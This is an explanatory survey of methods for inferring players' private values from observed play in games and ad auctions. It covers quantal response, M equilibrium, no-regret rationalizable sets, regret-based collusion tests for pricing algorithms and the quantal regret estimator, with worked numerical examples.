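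Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that comparisons across games can also reveal the distribution of the random terms. They hold a player's own payoffs fixed and change the opponent's payoffs to alter how the opponent behaves. In the small game, this would mean observing the row player's choices as the column player's frequency of Left varied. Up's advantage over Down changes in a straight line with that frequency, so any curve in the row player's response must come from the random terms. Once the analyst knows their distribution, changing the player's own payoffs reveals how much the player values different amounts of money.

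In a matching pennies experiment, the data strongly rejected the logit rule. Very small and very large errors were more common than the rule predicts, and medium-sized ones were rarer. Participants also tended to choose whichever action was at the top of the screen. Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected quantal response for 70% of participants under the usual restrictive assumptions, and for 30% when they let utility and errors take flexible forms that could differ between people.

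These results can be used to infer utilities without assuming the logit rule, but this requires many games with deliberately varied payoffs. A search company could vary its reserve prices or positions, but it would still have to assume that advertisers make the same kinds of errors under each set of rules.

### Keeping only the order

A regular QRE still assumes that players know how often their opponents choose each action. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, object that this is a lot to ask of people who make mistakes. Even a perfectly rational player could not solve the logit equations exactly. Their alternative, M equilibrium, keeps only two requirements:

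- Players choose an action more often if they believe it has a higher expected payoff.
- Their beliefs about the opponents may be wrong, but must rank their own actions in the same order as the opponents' actual behaviour does.

In the small game with *x* at 10, Down is better than Up whenever the column player goes Left less than 91% of the time. The column player actually goes Left 68% of the time, but a row player who expects 30% or 90% still ranks the actions correctly.

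M equilibrium predicts a range of behaviour instead of a single set of frequencies, but the range can be quite narrow. If two players have two actions each, an M equilibrium covers at most a quarter of the possible combinations of frequencies, and with three actions each it usually covers at most one thirty-sixth. Goeree and Louis tested the idea with five versions of matching pennies for which Nash equilibrium and several kinds of QRE make the same predictions. Players' choices and stated beliefs differed significantly between versions, and the beliefs did not match the opponents' actual choices in any of them. These results contradict QRE but are compatible with M equilibrium.

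However, an analyst who has data only on choices cannot tell M equilibrium from regular QRE. Goeree and García-Pola (2023) note in *S Equilibrium* that M equilibrium allows exactly the behaviour that some regular QRE could produce. In one of their experiments, players chose one of three actions 88% of the time and each of the others 6% of the time. At those frequencies, one of the rare actions would have earned just as much as the popular one, so no regular QRE fits. The players' average beliefs were wrong and made the popular action look slightly better. M equilibrium cannot explain this either, because it does not allow beliefs that change the ranking of the actions.

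The ordering limits what the utilities can be. The row players in the small game chose Up less often than Down, so the Nash estimate of 13.7 becomes an upper limit on *x*. If they chose Up 65% of the time in other rounds where Left was played 90% of the time, Up must have been the better action in those rounds, and *x* would have to be above 10.1. The analyst would then know that *x* is between 10.1 and 13.7 without knowing the precision parameter.

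The drawback is that the analyst ignores how often players make mistakes, as in the Nash calculation. Goeree and García-Pola similarly complain that, in a choice between $10 and nothing, M equilibrium allows people to take the money anywhere from half the time to always. The ordering also doesn't reveal the scale of the payoffs, so the limits on *x* still depend on knowing that Down pays 9 or 10.

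Near-ties between payoffs are another difficulty. The column players in the small game usually chose Left although Right earned slightly more, so no value of *x* makes the observed frequencies an M equilibrium. Left would have earned more if the row players had chosen Up less than 9.1% of the time. Across all sessions of the experiment they chose it 7.9% of the time, so the violation may be due to chance.

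## What can be inferred from low regret alone?

Equilibrium and quantal response models make assumptions about individual choices. Nekipelov and colleagues make an assumption only about the record as a whole. They assume that an advertiser's average profit over a period, such as a week, is close to what it would have earned by using the best single bid throughout. The advertiser may change bids for any reason, misjudge its rivals and never reach an equilibrium. It only has to understand the rules and place the same value on a click throughout the period.

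### Regret and equilibrium

Players in a Nash equilibrium are best responding, so they have almost no regret over a long record. But players can have no regret without being in a Nash equilibrium. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example using rock-paper-scissors, where each player gets 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and −6 for a tie. Suppose one player plays Scissors and the other plays Paper, and they swap every round. Each wins half the rounds and averages zero. Always playing Rock would also have averaged zero, always playing Scissors −2.5 and always playing Paper −3.5, so neither player has any regret.

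Yet a player who noticed the pattern could have won every round by playing Rock instead of Paper. Swap regret measures this missed opportunity as the average gain a player could have made by replacing every use of one action with another, choosing the replacement separately for each action. Here swap regret is 1 point a round, while ordinary regret is zero.

Each kind of regret corresponds to a kind of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and each player does best by obeying. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation, and the only alternative is to commit to a fixed action.

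| If, over the whole record, | the frequencies of play form |
|---|---|
| no player has regret | a coarse correlated equilibrium |
| no player has swap regret | a correlated equilibrium |
| no player has regret, and the players' choices are independent | a Nash equilibrium |

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. An analyst who assumes low regret therefore does not have to decide which of the three the players reached.

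The frequencies of outcomes can form a correlated equilibrium even if the players never stop changing their actions. If the rock-paper-scissors players take turns best responding to each other's last move, they cycle forever through the same six outcomes, whose frequencies form such an equilibrium.

### How simple rules keep regret low

Low regret is a plausible assumption partly because it is easy to achieve, although not every sensible rule achieves it. Suppose a player of matching pennies always shows the side that would have won more often so far. An opponent who knows this can win every round, even though the player would have won at least half of them by showing the better of the two sides throughout. Any predictable rule has this weakness, so the player has to randomise.

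A rule called exponential weights does this by favouring actions that would have paid well in the past. If $U_a$ is the total that action *a* would have earned so far, and *h* is the largest possible payoff in a round, the player chooses *a* with a probability proportional to

$$(1+\eta)^{U_a/h},$$

where *η* is the learning rate. Suppose payoffs are 0 or 1 and *η* is 1, so an action's weight doubles each time it would have paid. If Up would have paid three times and Down once, their weights are 8 and 2, and the player goes Up 80% of the time. This is the logit rule applied to total past payoffs instead of expected payoffs.

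With a suitable learning rate, the expected regret after *n* rounds with *k* actions is at most

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}},$$

whatever the other players do. For five possible bids and payoffs between $0 and $10, the limit is 80 cents a round after 1,000 rounds and 8 cents after 100,000. A player who sees only the payoff of the chosen action can use a similar rule, which also tries every action occasionally. Its limit after 100,000 rounds is 24 cents.

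Hartline notes that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. This is an argument for assuming low regret rather than equilibrium when advertisers use bidding software. The analyst doesn't need to know which software they use, as long as it keeps regret low.

### From regret to a range of values

Suppose an advertiser values a click at *v*. In each round, its bid gives it some probability of a click and some expected payment. Because advertisers cannot change their bids after every search, Nekipelov and colleagues treat a batch of auctions as one round. If the advertiser had instead bid *b′* in every round, with the other advertisers' bids unchanged, its average probability of a click would have changed by Δ*P*(*b′*) and its average payment by Δ*C*(*b′*).

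Switching to *b′* would have changed the advertiser's average profit by *v*Δ*P*(*b′*) − Δ*C*(*b′*). If its regret is at most *ε*, this gain cannot exceed *ε* for any alternative, so

$$v\,\Delta P(b')\le \Delta C(b')+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }b'.$$

Dividing by Δ*P*(*b′*) gives a limit on *v*. An alternative that would have brought more clicks gives an upper limit. One that would have brought fewer gives a lower limit, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. The value must therefore satisfy

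$$\max_{b':\,\Delta P(b')<0}\frac{\Delta C(b')+\varepsilon}{\Delta P(b')}\;\le\; v\;\le\;\min_{b':\,\Delta P(b')>0}\frac{\Delta C(b')+\varepsilon}{\Delta P(b')}.$$

When *ε* is zero, these limits are the costs of the extra clicks, as in Varian's calculation. In the earlier example with three advertising positions, the middle advertiser's value is then between $1.90 and $2.40. If the advertiser's regret could be as much as $20 a day, the range would widen to $1.70–$2.60.

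In a series of first-price auctions, a bidder always bids $5, and the highest rival bid is $2, $4, $6 or $8 equally often. The bidder wins half the auctions and pays an average of $2.50 per auction. The alternatives are to bid $2, $4, $6 or $8, and the bidder would win any ties.

| Alternative bid | Auctions won | Average payment | ΔP | ΔC | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25% | $0.50 | −0.25 | −$2.00 | v is at least 8 − 4ε |
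| $4 | 50% | $2.00 | 0 | −$0.50 | ε is at least 0.5 |
| $6 | 75% | $4.50 | 0.25 | $2.00 | v is at most 8 + 4ε |
| $8 | 100% | $8.00 | 0.50 | $5.50 | v is at most 11 + 2ε |

The bidder's regret is at least 50 cents per auction, whatever the item was worth. A bid of $4 would have won the same auctions for $1 less each, which averages to 50 cents over all the auctions, won and lost. A regret of 50 cents is consistent with any value from $6 to $10, and a regret of 75 cents with any value from $5 to $11.

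The rationalizable set consists of the pairs of value and regret that fit the record. For any one alternative bid, the pairs that satisfy the condition lie on one side of a straight line, because *v* and *ε* enter the condition linearly. The rationalizable set is where all these half-planes overlap, so it is convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two pairs in the set is also in it. In the example, a value of $6 with a regret of 50 cents fits, and so does $11 with 75 cents, so the pair halfway between them, $8.50 with 62.5 cents, must fit too. Because the set is convex, the possible values at each level of regret form a single interval. Nekipelov and colleagues warn that the set can have any shape in other games, where utility may not be linear in the unknown quantity.

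### How much data does the method need?

A search company can work out what any other bid would have brought by rerunning its past auctions with that bid. If it reruns all of them, the rationalizable set for that record contains no sampling error. In practice, there may be too many auctions to rerun, so the company takes a sample of *N*. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that the distance between the estimated set and the true one shrinks at a rate of

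$$\left(\frac{\log N}{N}\right)^{\gamma/(2\gamma+1)},$$

where *γ* measures how smoothly an advertiser's costs rise with its clicks. (The distance is how far a point in either set can be from the nearest point in the other. The theorem also assumes an upper limit on regret, since the set is otherwise unbounded.)

In the least smooth case they consider, *γ* is 1 and the exponent is one third. Increasing the sample from 10,000 auctions to 80,000 then reduces the error by about 46%. The error in Athey and Nekipelov's equilibrium estimates is inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so the same increase would halve it. Dropping the equilibrium assumption therefore increases sampling error only slightly.

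However, a larger sample does not narrow the range of values that fit at a given level of regret. In the first-price example, an analyst who knew the rivals' bids perfectly still could not tell whether the item was worth $6 or $10.

### How much regret should the analyst allow?

The rationalizable set always contains the bidder's true value and true regret, but the analyst does not know how large the regret was. If the analyst allows too little regret, the range of possible values can exclude the true one, while allowing too much can make the range too wide to be useful. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, warn that estimating the unknown payoffs and the level of regret together may produce uninformative sets.

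The analyst could set the allowed regret at the limit that a learning rule guarantees. If the first-price bidder used exponential weights with five possible bids and payoffs in a $10 range, its expected regret after 1,000 auctions would be at most 80 cents. With that limit, the bidder's value could be anywhere from $4.80 to $11.20. After 100,000 auctions, the limit would be 8 cents and no value would fit, so the analyst could conclude that the bidder was not using such a rule.

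Another option is the min-regret estimate, the value with the least regret. It doesn't require a figure for *ε*, but it adds the assumption that the player's regret was as low as the record allows. The estimate may also not be unique. In the first-price example, every value from $6 to $10 has the minimum regret of 50 cents.

Nekipelov and colleagues choose their own estimates by minimising relative regret, which is regret as a share of the profit from the best single bid. In the example, this gives an estimate of $10, because the best profit at that value is $3 and the regret of 50 cents is 17% of it. At $6, the best profit is $1, so the same regret is 50% of it. When regret is positive, minimising relative regret never gives a lower estimate than minimising absolute regret, because a higher value makes the best profit larger. Nisan and Noti use absolute regret because it gave more accurate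 estimates in their data.

### The min-regret estimate in the small game

In the small game, the row player earned 8.29 + 0.07*x* a round on average. Always playing Down would have earned 9.32, and always playing Up 0.68*x*. The regret at each candidate value is therefore the larger of

$$1.03-0.07x\quad\text{(for Down)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.61x-8.29\quad\text{(for Up)}.$$

The first line falls as *x* rises and the second rises, so regret is lowest where they cross. There, Up and Down would have earned the same against the column player's actual choices, which is the condition for a mixed Nash equilibrium. The min-regret estimate is therefore 13.7, the same as the Nash estimate. If *x* must be a whole number, the estimate is 13, where regret is 0.12, compared with 0.25 at 14. Nisan and Noti note that the two methods agree in every two-by-two game when the candidate values are not restricted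 to a grid.

This estimate is as far from the true value of 10 as the previous one, because choosing the least regret assumes that the row player's regret was 0.07, the lowest possible value, when it was actually 0.33. Using only this lowest point also discards the other information in the rationalizable set.

| Regret allowed | Range for x |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13.3 to 13.8 |
| 0.20 | 11.9 to 13.9 |
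| 0.33 | 10.0 to 14.1 |
| 0.50 | 7.6 to 14.4 |

The range grows mostly downwards because the players reached Up-Left in only 7% of rounds. Lowering *x* by 1 changes the row player's regret by 0.07, whereas raising it by 1 above 13.7 adds 0.61. Like the quantal response models, the rationalizable set depends on how rarely the row player went Up. If the row player had gone Up in half the rounds, independently of the column player, the two lines would have been equally steep and the range would have grown equally in both directions.

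### Advertisers on Microsoft's search engine

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to Microsoft's search advertising. They chose nine accounts from one industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, because these advertisers were probably using software. Each account contained many listings, which are individual ads with their own bids. For every listing, they used a week of data to find the value with the least relative regret.

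On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the estimated value of a click to them, which is consistent with the theory of GSP auctions. Listings with more regret tended to have lower bids relative to their estimated values, but the correlation was small.

About 30% of the listings in an account had almost no regret, or negative regret. Regret on the rest was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of the best achievable profit. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the first group had reached a stable state and that advertisers were still learning how to bid on the others. Regret of up to 40% is hard to call low, though, and many values would fit those listings about equally well.

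Nobody knows what the clicks were worth to these advertisers, so the study shows that the method can produce plausible estimates but not that they are accurate. The figure of 60% also depends partly on using relative regret. For listings with positive regret, minimising absolute regret would have given the same or lower values, and therefore no more shading. In the first-price example, a bid of $5 is 50% of the inferred value if the analyst minimises relative regret, but could be anywhere from 50% to 83% if the analyst minimises absolute regret.

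For a few listings, the estimated value was below the average bid. Nekipelov and colleagues think the value of a click may have changed during the week, which would violate the assumption of a fixed value. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) computes the same kind of set in six more markets, again for the advertisers that changed their bids most often.

### When the private value keeps changing

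For some sellers, the private quantity changes from one decision to the next. A dealer in used phones, for example, pays a different amount for each phone. An analyst who sees only the asking prices doesn't know which cost went with each price, so they can't calculate regret for a single candidate value. Lomys and Magnolfi instead estimate the distribution of costs.

Suppose a dealer lists each phone at either $100 or $120. On a given day, a phone has a 50% chance of selling at the lower price and a 30% chance at the higher one. The two prices are equally profitable for a phone that cost the dealer $70. The lower price is better for phones that cost less than that, and the higher price is better for phones that cost more. If the dealer lists 60% of phones at $100 and has no regret at any cost level, about 60% of the phones must have cost less than $70.

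Many distributions satisfy this condition. For example, 60% of the phones could have cost $50 and 40% could have cost $90, or the two costs could have been $20 and $100. If half had cost $50 and half $90, the dealer must have listed some of the $90 phones, a tenth of all the phones, at the wrong price. The dealer would have lost $4 a day in expected profit on each of these, or an average of 40 cents over all the phones, so this distribution fits only if the analyst allows at least that much regret.

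Lomys and Magnolfi's general method checks whether there is any way of matching costs to actions that satisfies two conditions:

- The costs add up to the candidate distribution.
- For each cost, no single fixed action would have earned more.

A joint distribution that meets these conditions is called a Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. Lomys and Magnolfi prove that the frequencies of play approach the set of such equilibria if and only if every player's regret disappears in the long run for each cost the player might have. The frequencies may keep moving within the set, so a longer record does not necessarily reveal a single distribution of costs.

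The analyst has to allow for some regret because the record is finite. Lomys and Magnolfi base this allowance on the guarantees of learning algorithms, which makes the results conservative. In a simulated pricing game, costs followed a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. After 500,000 rounds, the 95% confidence region still included standard deviations as high as 9.30. After 4 million rounds, it covered means from 2.83 to 3.15 and standard deviations from 0.83 to 1.61.

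The simulated sellers' actual regret was about a hundredth of the amount allowed. When Lomys and Magnolfi based the allowance on regret in the simulations, 100,000 rounds were enough for precise estimates. An analyst with real data cannot observe regret directly, and so needs further assumptions about the market or the algorithm to justify a smaller allowance.

They then applied the method to Swappa, an online marketplace for used phones, using prices from July to December 2023. They estimated the chance of a sale from all the listings and measured each price relative to the price of the same model at Decluttr, a large reseller. The two busiest sellers had an average cost per phone about $56–$91 below Decluttr's price and earned an average markup of about $21–$51 per phone.

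For a popular iPhone 13, their markups were $29–$69, compared with an estimated $82–$136 at Gazelle, a company that buys and resells phones itself. For an iPhone 11, Gazelle's range overlapped with theirs. The Gazelle figures assume that shipping, inspection and repairs add 10–30% to what the company pays for a phone.

Lomys and Magnolfi assumed, but did not observe, that the Swappa sellers used pricing algorithms with low regret. They also assumed that rivals' prices varied randomly around a stable pattern and that sellers could work out what other prices would have earned. In such a market, a seller with low regret chooses nearly the best price for each cost most of the time. The estimates therefore depend on near-optimal pricing, much as an equilibrium estimate would, but they explicitly allow for mistakes.

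### Would a stronger assumption narrow the range?

An analyst could assume low swap regret instead of low ordinary regret. Fewer values would then fit at a given level of regret, because low swap regret implies low ordinary regret. The earlier version of the paper, *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (Lomys, Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2021), took this approach. It linked low swap regret to Bayes correlated equilibrium, in which players would follow a mediator's recommendation even after hearing it.

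The 2024 version assumes only low ordinary regret and moves the stronger condition, low swap regret, to an appendix. Known methods can turn any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret, but sellers may not use them. Swap regret also shrinks more slowly, so the analyst has to allow for more of it in a record of the same length. Lomys and Magnolfi therefore say it is unclear which assumption would give narrower estimates in practice. The two assumptions are equivalent when players have only two actions.

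### Testing pricing algorithms for collusion

Hartline and co-authors use the same kind of inference to test whether sellers' algorithms are competing. In tests published in 2024 and 2025, they define competitive behaviour as low swap regret, because a rival can manipulate some algorithms that have only low ordinary regret, which can raise prices for consumers.

A regulator can apply the test without seeing the algorithm's code, but the seller's algorithm must occasionally try every price and record the probability of choosing it. If it chooses a price 10% of the time, ten times the total profit from those rounds is, on average, what the seller would have earned by always charging that price. The regulator uses these estimates to calculate swap regret for every cost the seller might have, then gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by taking the lowest result. The seller fails if that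 result is too high. Detecting regret half as large takes about four times as much data.

A colluding seller can pass the test because its cost is unknown. Suppose the phone dealer pays $50 for every phone but always charges $120 because of an understanding with a rival. At that cost, the dealer gives up $4 a day on each phone compared with charging $100. But charging $120 would cause no regret if the phones cost $70 or more, so the dealer would pass the test. Hartline reports that this happened in simulations, where colluding algorithms settled on prices that would have been competitive if costs had been higher. An analyst who used the same method to estimate costs would overestimate them.

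### Players who influence each other

Regret is calculated by holding the other players' actions fixed, but in a repeated game they may react to a change in a player's behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose two players cooperate in every round, each earning 8 a round, because each expects the other to retaliate against a defection. Each player's regret is 2 a round, since defecting throughout would have earned 10 a round if the other had kept cooperating.

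An analyst who assumed that the players had no regret would infer that the payoff from cooperating was at least 10. It is actually 8, and observing more rounds would not correct the error. Assuming low regret is weaker than assuming any equilibrium of the one-round game, but it still rules out strategies that make sense when players expect to meet again.

In a similar pricing example from Hartline, a seller commits to a high price because rivals will respond by raising theirs, which leaves every seller better off. This price leader has high regret and counts as non-competitive under the test, even if the sellers have no agreement. In the data, the leader looks the same as a seller who charges too much out of ignorance.

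In 2026, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues proposed a measure called repeated policy regret for games in which opponents respond to past play. Accounting for these responses could remove the apparent mistake in the prisoner's dilemma. If a player's first defection would have led the other to defect forever, always defecting would have earned only about 3.5 a round in the long run, so the cooperating players would have no regret. But the record contains only cooperation, so the analyst would have to assume how each player would have reacted to a defection.

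The objection matters less where each participant has little influence on the others. Lomys and Magnolfi recommend their method mainly for decentralised markets with many sellers, and regard collusion as the main concern in markets with only a few.

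## How does the quantal regret method work?

The min-regret estimate uses only the lowest point of the regret curve, but Nisan and Noti found a reason to use the rest of the curve in their ad-auction experiment. They had assigned each bidder a value per click and could calculate regret at any other value. For bidders with low values, regret rose slowly below the minimum and quickly above it. These bidders usually won the positions with the fewest clicks, so they would have had little regret if a click had been worth even less to them. The pattern was reversed for bidders with high values. The min-regret estimate also tended to be too high for low-value bidders, so moving it down, towards the flatter side of the curve, would have made it more accurate.

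The first version of this idea averaged all the candidate values, weighting each by one divided by its regret. In the small game, with candidates from 0 to 22, this gives an *x* of 10.5, which is closer to the true value of 10 than the min-regret estimate of 13.7. But these weights become infinite if regret reaches zero and make no sense if it is negative. The quantal regret method instead uses exponential weights, which work at any level of regret.

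### The algorithm

The analyst needs the record of play and a formula for the player's utility at each candidate value. The method then has four steps:

1. Choose a range for the private value and divide it into a grid of candidates.
2. For each candidate, calculate the regret of the observed play.
3. Give each candidate a weight of $e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}}$.
4. Take the weighted average of the candidates.

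As a formula, the estimate is

$$\hat v=\frac{\sum_v v\,e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(v)}}{\sum_v e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(v)}}.$$

Here λ is the regret-aversion parameter, which sets how fast the weights fall as regret rises. The precision parameter of the logit rule is also written λ, but the two are not interchangeable.

In the small game, regret is 1.03 − 0.07*x* when *x* is below 13.7 and 0.61*x* − 8.29 when it is above. Noti sets λ to 3 and uses candidate values of *x* from 0 to 22 in steps of 0.01. The table shows a few of them.

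| Candidate for x | Regret | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 13.7 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 3.91 | 0.00001 |

The weighted average of all 2,201 candidates is 10.2. The candidate with the largest weight is 13.7, but 89% of the total weight is on lower values. Limiting the candidates to whole numbers also gives 10.2. A grid of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 gives 8.8, because it has no candidate near the peak.

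The method also produces a single estimate when several values tie for the least regret. In the first-price example, where a bidder always bid $5, every value from $6 to $10 had the same minimum regret of 50 cents. With a range of $0 to $20 and λ set to 4, the quantal regret estimate is $8, although the bids provide no evidence that $8 is more likely than $6 or $10.

### What the player's own frequencies add

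Below 13.7, the regret curve has a slope of 0.07 because the row player went Up and the column player went Left in 7% of rounds. Above 13.7, the slope is 0.61 because the row player went Down and the column player went Left in 61% of rounds.

The position of the lowest point depends only on the column player, as in the Nash calculation. Suppose the column player goes Left 68% of the time and the row player chooses independently. The min-regret estimate is 13.7 whether the row player goes Up in 11%, 50% or 89% of rounds, but the quantal regret estimates are 10.4, 13.7 and 16.2. (The estimate for the actual data is 10.2 because the two players' choices were not exactly independent.)

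If the range of candidates had no limits, the average would have a simple formula. Writing $f_{UL}$ and $f_{DL}$ for the shares of rounds that ended at Up-Left and Down-Left, it is

$$\hat x=13.7+\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{f_{DL}}-\frac{1}{f_{UL}}\right).$$

As in the logit formula, the correction to 13.7 is negative if the player rarely played Up and positive if the player usually did. With the observed frequencies and λ = 3, the correction is −4.2, which gives an estimate of 9.5. Excluding negative values of *x* raises the estimate to 10.2.

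### Choosing the regret-aversion parameter

Nisan and Noti suggest setting λ to 1 divided by about 3% of a typical value. In the small game, the middle of the range is 11, and 3% of that is 0.33, so λ is about 3. A candidate with 0.33 more regret than another then gets 37% as much weight.

This rule adjusts λ to the units of measurement. If the analyst converts payoffs from dollars to cents, a typical value rises by a factor of 100 and λ falls by the same factor, so the estimate stays the same in real terms. The rule makes the same adjustment when the stakes themselves rise, whereas a logit model with a fixed precision does not. But no theory supports the figure of 3%.

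The table shows the estimate for the small game at other settings.

| λ | Estimate of x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 13.6 |
| Infinite | 13.7 |

When λ is zero, regret has no effect and the estimate is the average of all the candidates. As λ increases, the estimate first falls and then rises. A small λ is enough to rule out values near 20, where regret is very high, but it leaves values near zero with almost as much weight as those near the value with the least regret. As λ goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the candidate with the least regret.

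The analyst can't determine which λ to use from the record of play in a single game. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, make this point about a broader family of methods that weight candidates by an exponential function of some loss. They call the equivalent of λ a learning rate. It is a tuning parameter of the method rather than a feature of the world, so the analyst can't read it directly from the data.

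An analyst who knows every payoff in some other games can use them to choose a better λ. Noti learned λ for each of the 12 games in the experiment from the other 11 and got an average of 2.64, with a standard deviation of only 0.12. With λ at 2.64, the estimate for the small game would be 10.0. These results support the rule of thumb for similar games played by similar people, but a search company can't learn λ this way because it doesn't know any advertiser's value.

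### The pull towards the middle of the range

The quantal regret estimate also depends on which candidates the analyst includes. In the table, only the range of candidates changes, while the data and λ stay the same.

| Range of candidates | Middle of the range | Estimate of x |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to 22 | 6 | 9.6 |
| 0 to 22 | 11 | 10.2 |
| 5 to 22 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| 0 to 12 | 6 | 8.3 |
| 0 to 40 | 20 | 10.2 |

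The first four estimates move with the middle of the range, but extending the top from 22 to 40 has no effect because regret rises so steeply above 13.7 that the extra candidates have practically no weight. The choice of range strongly affects the estimate only on the side where the regret curve is flat. If the row player had gone Up in 89% of rounds, the curve would be flat on the high side instead, and the same extension would raise the estimate from 16.2 to 17.5.

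The pull is strongest when the data provide little information. If the row player had never gone Up, the quantal regret estimate would be 7.1, close to the midpoint between 0 and 13.7. If the range started at −10 instead of 0, the estimate would be 2.1. In both cases the data only rule out high values, and the analyst's choice of range determines the rest of the estimate.

The range of 0 to 22 came from the payoffs in the experiment, so it contained information that an analyst in the field would not have. Noti also tried ranges of up to 40 and found that the errors increased for all the methods she compared, since she had restricted them all to the same range. The true value of 10 is also close to the middle of the original range, so some of the 10.2 estimate's accuracy is luck.

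Limiting the range of candidates can make an estimate look more robust than it is. For the small game, halving λ from 3 to 1.5 lowers the quantal regret estimate to 9.3, and doubling it to 6 raises the estimate to 11.6. The logit estimate is more sensitive, going from 7.8 to 12.2 as its precision goes from half of 1.05 to double. But without limits on the candidates, the quantal regret estimate would go from 5.3 to 11.6, a wider spread than the logit estimate's.

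The same caution applies to field data. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) applied the method to Microsoft's search auctions, with candidate values from 1% to 600% of each advertiser's average bid. When a separate value was estimated for each day, the quantal regret estimates varied less than the min-regret estimates and implied more plausible amounts of bid shading.

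Stability is desirable if the value of a click changes little from day to day, but the pull towards the middle of the range would produce some of it anyway. With these candidates and an uninformative record, the method would return about three times the average bid every day, so each advertiser would seem to bid a third of its value. Noti and Syrgkanis also found that advertisers tended to change their bids in the direction that would have raised their recent profit if the estimated values were right, which is evidence that the estimates contain real information.

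### The Bayesian argument

Nisan and Noti justify the formula with a model of how likely each sequence of actions is. They assume that a sequence becomes exponentially less likely as its regret rises:

$$\Pr(\text{actions}\mid v)=\frac{e^{-\lambda\,\text{regret}(v)}}{Z(v)}.$$

The normalizing constant *Z* makes the probabilities of all possible sequences add up to 1. If all the candidates were equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the probability of each one given the data is proportional to this expression. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. If *Z* is the same for every candidate, it cancels and leaves the quantal regret formula.

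Nisan and Noti assume that *Z* is constant. In general it depends on *v*, because changing the private value changes the regret of every sequence the player could have chosen. The same difficulty arises in statistical models of social networks and the spread of disease, where the normalizing function depends on the unknown parameter and is often too hard to calculate. *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Park and Haran, 2017) compares algorithms for such models.

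In the small game, *Z* is easy to calculate. Take the column player's choices as given and treat the row players as one player making *T* = 200 choices. The best fixed action would have earned the same amount whichever sequence the row player chose, so it cancels from the probabilities. What remains is a separate factor for each round:

$$\Pr(a_1,\dots,a_T\mid v)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{(\lambda/T)\,u(a_t,c_t;v)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{(\lambda/T)\,u(a',c_t;v)}},$$

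where $a_t$ and $c_t$ are the row and column players' actions in round *t*. This is the logit rule with a precision of λ/*T*, or 0.015. A player with such a low precision chooses almost at random. For any *x* between 0 and 22, the model predicts that the row player goes Up in 47–52% of rounds.

The row players went Up in 11% of rounds. Under the model, this is extremely unlikely at every candidate value, but least unlikely when Up is as bad as possible. Bayes' rule with the correct *Z* therefore favours the lowest candidates and gives an estimate of about 1.3, rather than the 10.2 obtained by leaving *Z* out.

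The model still fails when λ is fitted to the data. The best fit has an *x* of about −2, because each factor in the product compares Up and Down against the column player's action in the same round, which the row player could not see before choosing. This calculation undermines the method's derivation from a probability model, but it does not show that the quantal regret estimate is inaccurate.

An analyst can also defend the formula by treating regret as a loss, meaning a penalty for how badly a candidate fits the data, without claiming that the formula describes the probability of each sequence. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) argue in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* that an analyst can update beliefs about a quantity by multiplying the initial probability of each candidate by $e^{-\text{loss}}$. This does not require a model of the data, so there is no *Z* that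 depends on the unknown value.

The argument relies on coherence, the condition that an analyst with two batches of data should reach the same conclusion whether they use them together or one after the other. The loss on the combined data must therefore equal the sum of the losses on the two batches. Average regret does not satisfy this condition. Suppose a second batch of 200 rounds has the same frequencies as the first. If the analyst pools the batches, average regret is unchanged and the estimate is still 10.2. If the analyst updates on the first batch and then the second, each candidate's weight is squared, which is equivalent to setting λ to 6, and the estimate is 11.6.

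Total regret would equal the sum of the batches' regrets in this example, but it does not always. If the best fixed action differs between the two batches, a single action for the whole record earns less than the two separate ones, so regret over the whole record is less than the sum.

### How much should a longer record count?

Nisan and Noti define regret as an average per round, but their procedure for first-price auctions adds it up over all rounds. This changes the quantal regret estimate but not the min-regret estimate, since the same value minimises the total and the average. Adding up regret over 200 rounds has the same effect as raising λ from 3 to 600, and the quantal regret estimate for the small game becomes 13.7. An analyst who uses the rule of thumb should therefore use average regret, as Noti does in her later paper.

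Because the method uses the average, 200 rounds and 200,000 rounds with the same frequencies and the same λ give the same estimate of 10.2. The weights also have the same standard deviation, 3.4, even though the longer record contains far less sampling error, so their spread can't serve as a margin of error. Even methods with a firmer statistical basis can have this problem. *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) notes that replacing the likelihood with a measure of discrepancy can avoid the normalizing constant, but that the resulting probabilities are not calibrated in general. A range with a stated probability of 90% may therefore contain the truth much more or less often than that.

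In the methods that Martin and Syring study, the exponent is the learning rate times the total loss, so the data outweigh the initial beliefs as the record grows. The weights then concentrate around the value that minimises the expected loss. This is useful when that value is the one the analyst wants to estimate, but in the small game regret is lowest at 13.7, while the true value is 10. An analyst who lets λ grow with the record therefore ends up with the min-regret estimate and its error.

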